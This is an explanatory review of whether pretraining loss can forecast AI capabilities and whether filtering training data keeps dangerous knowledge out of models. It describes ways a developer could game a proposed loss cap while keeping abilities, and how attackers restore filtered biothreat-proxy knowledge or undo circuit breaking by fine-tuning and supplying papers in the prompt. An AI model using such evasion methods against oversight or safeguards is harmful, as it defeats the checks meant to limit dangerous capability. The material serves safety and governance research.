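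*Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to a small set of high-entropy tokens and trains on the low-entropy majority by ordinary next-token prediction, so the model still learns from the whole text.

High entropy may be a good sign of where a model should reason, but giving a model higher entropy overall may not improve its reasoning. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) changed the pretraining objective to make models' predictions either more spread out or more concentrated, then applied reinforcement learning. The models with more concentrated predictions ended up reasoning better, even though they had fewer open choices to explore.

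## Whether average loss can forecast capabilities

To forecast an ability from loss, a developer has to predict the next model's average loss and then estimate the ability from that loss. If the gains come from a few tokens, the second step is less reliable, because a small change in average loss can accompany a large change in what the model can do.

### What a fall of 0.1 nats can mean

If the average loss falls by δ and the whole fall comes from a share f of the tokens, the loss on those tokens falls by an average of δ/f. For example, if the average loss falls by 0.1 nats and the whole fall comes from 5% of the tokens, the loss on those tokens falls by an average of 0.1/0.05 = 2 nats.

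| Share of tokens that improve | Mean fall on each | Typical rise in the probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| 5% | 2 | 7.4 times |
| 1% | 10 | 22,000 times |

The last row is close to impossible. Loss can't go below zero, so these tokens would need a mean starting loss of at least 10 nats, or a typical probability of 1 in 22,000 or less. This limits how concentrated real gains can be. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.14 nats between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If 5% of tokens account for the whole drop, their loss fell by an average of 2.8 nats, which is possible if o3's base model typically gave them a probability below 6%. If 1% of tokens account for it, their loss fell by an average of 14 nats, which is very implausible.

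The effect on a multi-step solution can be much larger than the effect on one token. If a solution depends on m hard tokens whose mean loss is ℓ, the probability that the model gets all of them right is

$$P = e^{-m\ell}, \qquad\text{and a fall of } \delta/f \text{ in } \ell \text{ multiplies } P \text{ by } e^{m\delta/f}$$

With five such tokens and a mean loss of 4 nats, P is about 1 in 485 million. If the loss on them falls to 2 nats, P rises to 1 in 22,000. If the same 0.1-nat drop in average loss is spread evenly over the whole text, P rises only 1.6 times, even though both models have the same average loss. The formula counts one way of writing the solution, and other ways may also be right, so the true chance of success is higher in every case.

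### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

In a November 2026 analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out the company's unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times faster. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

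Under a power law, steady growth in computation removes the same fraction of the excess loss every year, so the yearly fall in nats should get smaller. The steeper fall therefore means that either OpenAI's computation grew much faster in 2026, or its methods and data improved, or something about the measurement changed. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would help separate the first explanation from the others.

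The forecast depends heavily on which line is used. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and OpenAI's unreleased model is at 0.732. If loss falls by 0.156 nats a year, a model would reach that range in two and a half to four months. If it falls by 0.022 nats a year, that would take about one and a half to two and a half years.

Some objections concern the measurement. According to thezvi, the possible tokenizer problem is the change from cl100k, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used, to o200k. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it usually splits a text into fewer tokens. If it needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's test code, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. Real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could then look like no improvement. An uncorrected change would make the first line too flat and the ratio between the lines' slopes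 too large. It would not explain a steep fall two years later, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The test set's small size is a separate problem. All the models are tested on the same text, so differences between their losses are more reliable than any single loss. But in a small sample, a few files can strongly affect the average. If newer training data happens to resemble those files, the average falls without a matching improvement on other code.

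Ivanov cites Toby Ord's objection that OpenAI measures loss on code, while recent models have had more code-focused training. The steep line could therefore partly reflect a shift in training toward code. Ivanov found that the choice of text makes little difference to the relation between loss and benchmark scores in open models. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI changed its training mixture in early 2026, and Ord's objection depends on whether it did.

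gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the measurements but argues that publicly known events largely explain the jump. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved that problem, it could apply all the delayed research together and use the computing power that had built up. gw estimates five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which leaves room for another large training run of three to four months. gw doesn't claim certainty, but calls this account the hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

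If gw is right, the steep line reflects a company catching up, and the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to future loss. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the unreleased model of November 2026, loss fell from about 0.91 to 0.732, or roughly 0.05 nats a year. At that rate, loss would reach 0.68 to 0.70 in about 8 to 13 months.

Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December. In an update that Techkoll reports, METR wrote that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The difference fits gw's account, since a delay specific to OpenAI would produce a sharper break in OpenAI's curve. However, such a delay would not explain a faster fall at Anthropic.

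### Why capability indices show no matching break

If lower loss means greater ability, scores should also have started to rise faster in early 2026. According to Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR wrote in a research note on 5 December that they see no break at that time in the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index, although they would have expected one. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, such as in long written reasoning. Improvement in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. Both indices let models use output tokens freely, and OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their progress came from lower loss and how much from better use of output tokens. METR offers this only as a possible explanation, and the note received less review than its usual reports.

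For this to produce a straight line, gains from using output tokens would have to slow at about the time that pretraining sped up. Suppose the index rises by a points for each nat of lost loss and by u points a year from better use of output:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = a\left(-\frac{dL}{dt}\right) + u$$

If a is 50 and the index rises by 14 points a year, pretraining contributed about 1 point a year before February 2026 and 8 afterwards. Gains from other sources must then have fallen from 13 points a year to 6. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but would otherwise be a coincidence.

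The value of *a* is uncertain, and a large value would count against the explanation. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 137 for GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's version of the index. Neither is a reasoning model, and their losses are 0.904 and 0.876. If loss accounted for the whole difference in scores, *a* would be about 360, and a fall of 0.156 nats would add 56 points. No index has risen that fast. Part of GPT-4.5's lead may come from better later training, or each nat of reduced loss may now add fewer points, perhaps because more of the recent fall is specific to code. Either way, we can't derive a fixed ratio between loss and ability from these two models.

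The two measures also diverged earlier, when the index began rising faster without a similar change in loss. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces the index, found that the highest scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's loss barely moved during most of that time, so a forecast based on loss would have missed the largest recorded change in how fast the index rises.

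A separate analysis by Epoch AI gives some support to METR's explanation. Three of the four capability measures it examined sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits. If so, the measured pace depends on the resources a test allows. Scoring OpenAI's models with a small, fixed number of output tokens would test METR's hypothesis directly, and a break in 2026 should then appear.

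nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments that began in 2024, separates the index by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement about doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's about doubled only in late 2025. The comment asks why the later break shouldn't simply be the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI. On that reading, the bends in the index date the spread of a later stage of training, and there is no reason for them to coincide with bends in loss.

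### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's three drawbacks

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in reply to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss. He accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength right after pretraining. His loss curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and, as 机器之心 reports, ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, so in this case loss and scores improved together.

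The first drawback Kaplan gives is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A cap set anywhere between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Faisal gives another example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

Measuring loss again after reinforcement learning would probably not solve this. In the swapping experiments on Qwen models, reinforcement learning changed a model's preferred token at only 1% to 4% of positions, and an average over human text would give these positions no special weight. A finished model may even predict ordinary web pages worse than its base model does.

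According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. The upper bound fails because later training can add ability without changing the loss. The lower bound also needs care, because a lower average loss guarantees some improvement, but not necessarily in mathematics, as in the invented text used earlier. Memorising text similar to the test set would weaken the lower bound further.

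The second drawback is that a developer could raise the measured loss while barely reducing the model's abilities. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter "Z", but a milder version is enough to get around a cap. Suppose that one token in a thousand contains a Z, and that the developer subtracts 100 from the model's score for every such token. The loss on those tokens rises by almost 100 nats, and the average loss by about 0.1. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would go from 0.761 to about 0.86, close to GPT-4.5's, yet the model could still write programs and proofs, with a few awkward spellings.

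Capping each token's loss at 10 nats would reduce this effect from 0.1 to less than 0.01. The cap would not help with other changes, such as halving all the model's scores before converting them into probabilities. Halving the scores makes every prediction less confident and usually raises average loss. The most likely token at each position stays the same, however, so a model that always writes its most likely token would produce exactly the same text. Anyone with access to the model could undo the change by doubling the scores.

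Larsen and colleagues expect auditors who can read the training code and data to notice crude tricks, and suggest that auditors could also train a model further to bring out hidden ability. Other cases are harder to judge, because a company might have a good reason to change its tokenizer, train a model to predict several tokens at once, or add data that happens to worsen the measured loss. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap as part of a wider agreement, but think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, even the abilities that matter most to the proposal could improve while loss stayed constant.

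The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone could change how developers train models. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan expects it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make a model depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A cap would also change the relation between loss and capabilities that it relies on, because models at a given loss would receive more later training than before. Kaplan proposes tracking loss together with the abilities of finished models, their capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

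### Scores at equal loss in open models

Ivanov estimated how quickly the conversion from loss to ability is changing. The study used 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. These were all the models with both an index score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the researchers' machine. They fitted

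$$\text{index score} \approx c_0 - c_1 L + c_2\,t$$

where L is the base model's average loss, corrected for the tokenizer, and t is the finished model's release date. The fit explained 90% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.90). At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

The highest scores among open reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, so the gain at fixed loss was 52% of the total. Lower loss would account for the other 6.4 points or so. Ivanov infers that a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result also holds for the leading closed models. It may not hold for them, especially because companies under a cap would have more reason to improve everything else.

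Even with an R² of 0.90, a typical error is about a third of the usual spread in scores, because a tenth of the variance is unexplained and the square root of 0.1 is 0.32. The models differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred, which makes it easier to rank them than to predict the next improvement among the best models. The equation also included release date as well as loss. The date stands in for better reinforcement learning, but also for anything else that improved over those 18 months, including training aimed at the benchmarks in the index.

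Ivanov measured loss on three mixes of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), each made up of three datasets. All the text appeared after the models' knowledge cut-offs, so they could not have memorised it. Losses on the three mixes agreed closely, but losses on single datasets agreed less consistently, which suggests that averaging over several sources makes the measure steadier.

### How training data changes the conversion

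Researchers can avoid some of the noise in benchmark scores by predicting a model's loss on the correct answers to test questions. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how this loss depends on the same model's loss on general text. Using more than 6,000 saved copies of models, they found that the relation usually follows a shifted power law:

$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

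E_text and E_test are the lowest losses a model trained on a given dataset can reach on the two kinds of text. K and κ determine how quickly an improvement on one carries over to the other. The relation held even for ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions on which one of the models never did better than guessing. Loss on the answer can therefore show progress before accuracy improves.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested what moves the curve by retraining models from scratch with one feature changed at a time, and added public models for comparison. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from the same collection had a visible effect. Changing the tokenizer or the network design had little effect once they measured loss per byte, even though one of the designs, Mamba, works quite differently from a standard transformer. Model size,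 context length and optimizer settings made little or no difference.

For example, suppose κ is 1, E_text is 0.6, E_test is 0.5, and K is 2 for one training corpus and 3 for another. If a model trained on each corpus has a loss of 0.8 on general text, their losses on the test answers are 0.9 and 1.1. A developer who switched to the second corpus but kept using the first curve would expect a test loss of 0.9, but the model would not reach it until its loss on general text fell to 0.73.

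The shift probably happens because different corpora improve a model's predictions on different groups of tokens. Textbooks give a model more training on the tokens that matter in exam questions, while general web pages give it more training on names and everyday phrasing. Two models trained on these corpora can then have the same average loss on a third text, even though their losses on particular tokens differ. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not break the losses down by token, so their results can't confirm this. The models they trained themselves had only about 420 million parameters, and none of their work concerns reinforcement learning.

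The finding fits the result of Du and colleagues, in which models trained on the same data scored alike at equal loss. It also means that a conversion from loss to benchmark scores, estimated from older models, can go out of date whenever developers improve their data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggest that developers do this often. They trained models on combinations of data and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models by benchmark scores instead of loss on a fixed text, which they considered unfair to models with different training data. Better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The training runs were small and the benchmarks fairly easy, so the proportions may differ for leading models.

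### Losses by subject and by token group

Some developers publish losses by subject, which is a step towards separating the tokens that matter. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the losses of the company's base models with those of open models on private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to mathematics problems. It also gives the share of 400 unpublished competition problems that each model solved after reinforcement learning. The losses below are in bits per byte so that models with different tokenizers can be compared.

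| Base model | Private code | Research papers | Worked mathematics | Problems solved after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 | 65% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 | 27% |
| Magic V5, smaller run | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 | 31% |
| Magic V5, larger run | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 | 72% |

The first three models have almost the same loss on code and papers, yet one solves more than twice as many problems as the others. Loss on mathematics doesn't help predict the results either, since DeepSeek's model has the highest of the four and still solves 65%. Magic suggests that Nemotron's later training was weaker. It also describes Nemotron as ahead of DeepSeek on every set of text, although its charts show a lower loss for DeepSeek on five of the seven. Another model, Kimi K3, wrote the worked solutions, so a low loss on them may partly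 reflect familiarity with its style.

The two Magic models are a closer comparison because they share a training recipe. The larger run used about ten times as much computation and lowered the loss on code by only 0.008 bits per byte, but the share of problems solved rose from 31% to 72%. Loss on worked mathematics fell by 0.060, so breaking down loss by subject gave a clearer sign of the improvement than loss on code alone. However, Magic set the amount of reinforcement learning in proportion to pretraining. The larger model may therefore also have received about ten times as much reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute the improvement to lower loss alone.

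Average loss on a single subject still mixes different kinds of tokens. A worked solution contains routine phrases and copied numbers as well as the few steps that required thought. The curves from OpenAI and Anthropic are coarser still, with one average loss for each model. It is unclear whether any leading developer has published losses by token group, but a developer that has run several base models on the same text could easily calculate them.

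A hypothetical example shows what these figures could add to a forecast. In a text, 85% of the tokens are easy, with a loss of 0.1 nats, and 10% are noise, with a loss of 5 nats. The remaining 5% are hard but learnable, and each new model halves the loss on them.

| Model | Loss on the learnable 5% | Average loss | Fall in the average | Chance of getting five such tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
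| A | 4 | 0.785 | | 1 in 485 million |
| B | 2 | 0.685 | 0.100 | 1 in 22,000 |
| C | 1 | 0.635 | 0.050 | 1 in 148 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.610 | 0.025 | 1 in 12 |

Problems that depend on five of these tokens go from practically impossible for model B to solvable one time in twelve for model D, but someone who saw only the averages would conclude that progress was running out. With the losses for each group, a forecaster could see that the loss on these tokens halves from each model to the next, expect a loss of 0.25 for the next model, and predict that it would get all five tokens right 29% of the time. That model's average loss would be only 0.0125 lower than model D's, at 0.5975.

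Such a forecast depends on how the developer chooses the groups. Sorting tokens by an old model's loss would exaggerate later gains, because the highest-loss group would include tokens on which that model happened to do unusually badly and almost any other model would do better. Sorting by several models' average loss, or by the loss of a model outside the comparison, reduces this bias. The developer would also need to define the groups by stretches of text rather than by tokens, so that a new tokenizer didn't change their membership.

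The developer would also have to separate out noise, since past losses can't distinguish random tokens from those that have been too hard for every model so far. Experts could take a sample of proofs or programs and mark the tokens that follow from the preceding text, and the developer could then track loss on only those tokens. For finished models, the developer would still have to combine these losses with results after reinforcement learning, because the base losses of GPT-4o and o3 wouldn't show the difference between the two models, however finely the text was divided.

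## Whether removing a few tokens can keep dangerous knowledge out

If a small share of the training text teaches a model something dangerous, a developer could leave that text out. This would help most with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or use "unlearning" to try to erase knowledge after pretraining, but anyone who has the parameters can usually undo both with a little further training. Teaching a model knowledge it never acquired should be harder.

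The main experiments leave out text based on its subject, such as medicine or virology, not on how hard its tokens are to predict. They are therefore good evidence about where a model gets its knowledge of a subject, but much weaker evidence about the role of hard-to-predict tokens in what it learns.

### Medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) is the most detailed test of filtering single tokens. Rathi and Radford tried to keep out medical knowledge instead of weapons knowledge, because models small enough for repeated experiments know so little about weapons that a drop in that knowledge would be too small to measure. Medicine was the forget domain, the knowledge they wanted the model to lack, and everything else was the retain domain. They defined medicine to include symptoms, treatments, human physiology,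 virology and immunology, but not psychology, public health or non-medical genetics. Biology was the hardest part of the retain domain to keep because it overlaps with medicine.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They then measured each model's loss on medical articles, biology preprints, and papers from other fields.

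### Labelling single tokens

Whether "virus" is a medical word depends on whether the text is about influenza or computer security. Nobody had labelled a large body of text token by token, so Rathi and Radford took their labels from the internal activity of another model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. The labelling had three steps:

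1. Claude models described each feature in words and picked out the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, Rathi and Radford had 600.
2. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were four standard deviations or more above their average activity.
3. A token next to a medical one also counted if at least one feature was active at all. They repeated this step until it added no more tokens, so that it could capture all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

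Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used the labels to train a classifier that needs much less. It is built on two small models, one processing text left to right and the other right to left. On web pages outside its training data, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 out of 1. F1 combines the share of medical tokens that the classifier finds with the share of its flagged tokens that are medical.

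They dropped the flagged tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads a medical token but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps the sentences intact, but the model can still learn something about medical words by using them to predict the ordinary words that follow. Removal was more effective, which fits the earlier evidence that a token matters both as context and as a prediction target.

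### Tokens against documents

Filtering whole documents is less precise than filtering tokens because medical and other text often appear in the same document. The token classifier labeled about 23% of documents as having no medical tokens and 37% as having more than 10%. A separate document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in them were medical. Removing those documents would therefore discard about one non-medical token for each medical one, and would still leave medical sentences in the remaining documents.

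A model can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French even though OpenAI trained it on English documents with only occasional French phrases.

To compare the two methods fairly, researchers trained 521-million-parameter models on text with 3% to 50% of all tokens filtered out. At the same loss on medicine, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology than the other method.

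Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran a separate comparison of document and token filtering on the same corpus. In their largest models, with about 1 billion parameters, both filters removed 20% of tokens. Relative to an unfiltered model, document filtering raised the loss on correct answers to test questions by 1.27 for medicine and 0.44 for biology, while token filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. Token filtering thus removed much more medical knowledge, but it also did more than twice the damage to biology. It was hardly more selective, since the ratio of the two effects was about 3 to 1 for both methods. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's result, because a token filter that removed less text might match the document filter on medicine with less harm to biology. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the amount of filtering at this model size.

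### What "7,000 times" means

The best-known figure from Rathi and Radford converts a difference in loss into a difference in computation. They first plot the loss of the unfiltered models on medical text against their training computation, on logarithmic axes. Next, they take a filtered model, trained with computation C_f, and find the point where the unfiltered curve has the same loss. If an unfiltered model needs only C_b to get there, the slowdown is

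$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C_b) = L_{\text{filtered}}(C_f)$$

For the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal, S is more than 7,000, so an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medicine with about one 7,000th of the computation. For document filtering, S is about 30. Both figures rise with model size because unfiltered models improve faster than filtered ones on medicine as they grow.

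A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a much smaller difference in loss than it sounds, because loss falls very slowly as training compute grows. If the unfiltered model's loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is training compute, then a filtered model with slowdown S has S^α times the loss of an unfiltered model trained with the same compute. Suppose α is 0.05 and the unfiltered loss is 2 nats. A 30-fold slowdown then corresponds to a filtered loss of 2.37 nats, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to 3.11 nats. The second slowdown is more than 200 times the first, but the loss is only 31% higher.

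The figure probably also depends on extending the curve to models smaller than any that were used to produce it. When text grows in proportion to model size, computation grows with the square of the size, so 1/7,000 of the computation corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series has 61 million.

### Answering medical questions and refusing them

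Loss is a slightly unfair test of masking, because masking directly stops the model from training to predict medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained their largest models further to answer questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did as well as the unfiltered model on questions about non-scientific subjects and about science outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology.

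Claude Sonnet 4 graded the models' open-ended answers to common health questions. The token-filtered models scored at most a tenth as high as the unfiltered model for correctness, and a quarter to a third as high for relevance and coherence. Some of the wrong answers were fluent explanations that lacked the medical facts. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, several filtered models compared temperatures, as if "cold" referred to the weather.

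Filtering might leave a model knowing too little about a subject to recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

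Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones to recognize the removed subject. As evidence, they report that the filtered model's internal activity separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model's, but separated neurology from infectious disease much less well. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it hard to set different rules for different areas of medicine.

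### Mislabelled text

The classifier disagreed with Gemma's labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, though each further increase did less harm. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by flagging more text, which removes nearly all of the medical tokens along with many harmless ones. A large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what is left, though its loss on them is higher.

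The labels can be fairly crude. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents flagged single tokens nearly as well as those trained on token labels. Timing matters more, since a filter that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than one used from the start.

Missing labels are a bigger problem when the forbidden subject is rare. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models on general text plus small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. When only half of the data was labeled, a filtered model had the same loss on the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training, so filtering slowed learning of those subjects by a factor of only about 1.2.

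They propose an alternative called GRAM, which gives each restricted subject its own small module inside the network. The developer can switch these modules off after training. With half the labels missing, GRAM lowered the figure from 85% to 60%, apparently because even unlabelled text on a subject mainly trains the module that already specialises in it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method, which also removed knowledge better than filtering when some labels were wrong.

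### Filtering documents about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used larger models and studied knowledge closer to the dangerous kind. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out "biothreat proxy knowledge", which is related to biological weapons but not hazardous in itself. Their main filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had extracted from 24,453 relevant papers. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which kept about half of them. Filtering with the classifier added less than 1% to the training computation.

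The usual test of this knowledge, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions with four options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore dropped questions that models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but somewhat better than chance on the ordinary multiple-choice version. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no apparent drop.

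Supplying the information in the prompt largely defeated the filter. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But every defence in the study, including circuit breaking, failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find the information with a search tool, a person could often find it too, so the model's help may add little.

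*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). The model showed no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose.

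This effect is much weaker than in the other two studies, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show why. Chen and colleagues could have set a stricter threshold for Anthropic's filter, but they chose one that left useful abilities intact. Their model also had little dangerous knowledge even without filtering.

### Bringing the knowledge back

Anyone with a model's parameters can train it on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with up to 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

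*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs only about 50 dollars in computing time. Good training data may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and that a truly hazardous collection would probably require scarce expertise.

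The medical experiments measured recovery by loss on PubMed articles and gave far smaller numbers. Glarou and Jaggi got these results with models of about 1 billion parameters. The changes in loss were measured before fine-tuning, relative to the unfiltered model.

| Method | Loss on general text | Loss on biology answers | Loss on medical answers | PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
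|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Suppression is the researchers' own method. Every 50 training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the most medical documents the filter removed, making them less probable. This multiplied the fine-tuning needed by 20, to 2.09 million tokens, but that is still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

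A hundred thousand tokens is at most a few dozen articles, which can't contain most of medicine. The attacked model has also been fine-tuned on PubMed articles, while the unfiltered model it has to match has not. Much of the recovery therefore probably comes from learning the vocabulary and format of medical papers. This may be why the loss recovers after 100,000 tokens here, while the models of O'Brien and colleagues, who tested recovery with questions, resisted it for hundreds of millions. Loss on a subject's text is evidently not always a good measure of how many of its facts a model knows, just as average loss is not always a good measure of ability.

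Rathi and Radford also found that knowledge was harder to recover by fine-tuning after token removal than after document filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, recovery after token removal took 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning, compared with 3 times for masking and 1.5 times for document filtering. Recovery thus took almost nine times as much fine-tuning after token removal as after document filtering, compared with 2.2 times in the smaller models of Glarou and Jaggi. Both studies found an advantage for token removal, but its size is uncertain.

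### Removable facts and general reasoning

Filtering works well for specific facts that appear in a limited part of the training text. A model has to read a disease's incubation period somewhere to learn it, and a developer can remove the passages that state it. Reasoning is harder to filter out because almost any text that argues, calculates or explains can teach it. A model trained without medical text still learns from law, engineering and mathematics how to compare explanations and carry out a plan.

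Several results support the first half of this distinction. In experiments by Roland and colleagues, each restricted subject had only about 0.25% as much text as the general data, yet leaving a subject out clearly weakened the model on it. The effect grew as models went from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which they can do from other text. As models get larger, a greater share of their improvement comes from knowledge specific to the subject.

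They also switched off the module for a subject and measured how much the loss on each token increased. The increase was concentrated on a small number of specialised tokens. This is the most direct evidence that knowledge of a subject affects few tokens, but it shows where the model uses the knowledge. The model may have learned it from many other tokens, including ordinary words in the same documents.

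The evidence that reasoning survives filtering is less direct. The filtered models of Rathi and Radford kept their scores on other sciences, and those of O'Brien and colleagues could use biological information from the prompt. Maiwald and colleagues found a similar split in models that predict missing parts of proteins instead of text. They removed all viral proteins from the training data and enlarged the model from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. With the increase in size, the filtered model improved 99% as much as the unfiltered one at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much in viral ones. The model could therefore learn part of what it needed for viral proteins from other proteins, but not most of it.

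None of these experiments tests demanding reasoning about the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues designed their questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them with the abstract, so they test reading. The language models had at most 6.9 billion parameters and no reinforcement learning on long written solutions. A much stronger model might derive some missing facts from basic chemistry and biology, or combine a few retrieved papers to reach a conclusion that none of them states. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective again in very capable models, which may learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. They add that such a model would have to reason at length about the subject, which would give monitoring systems more to detect.

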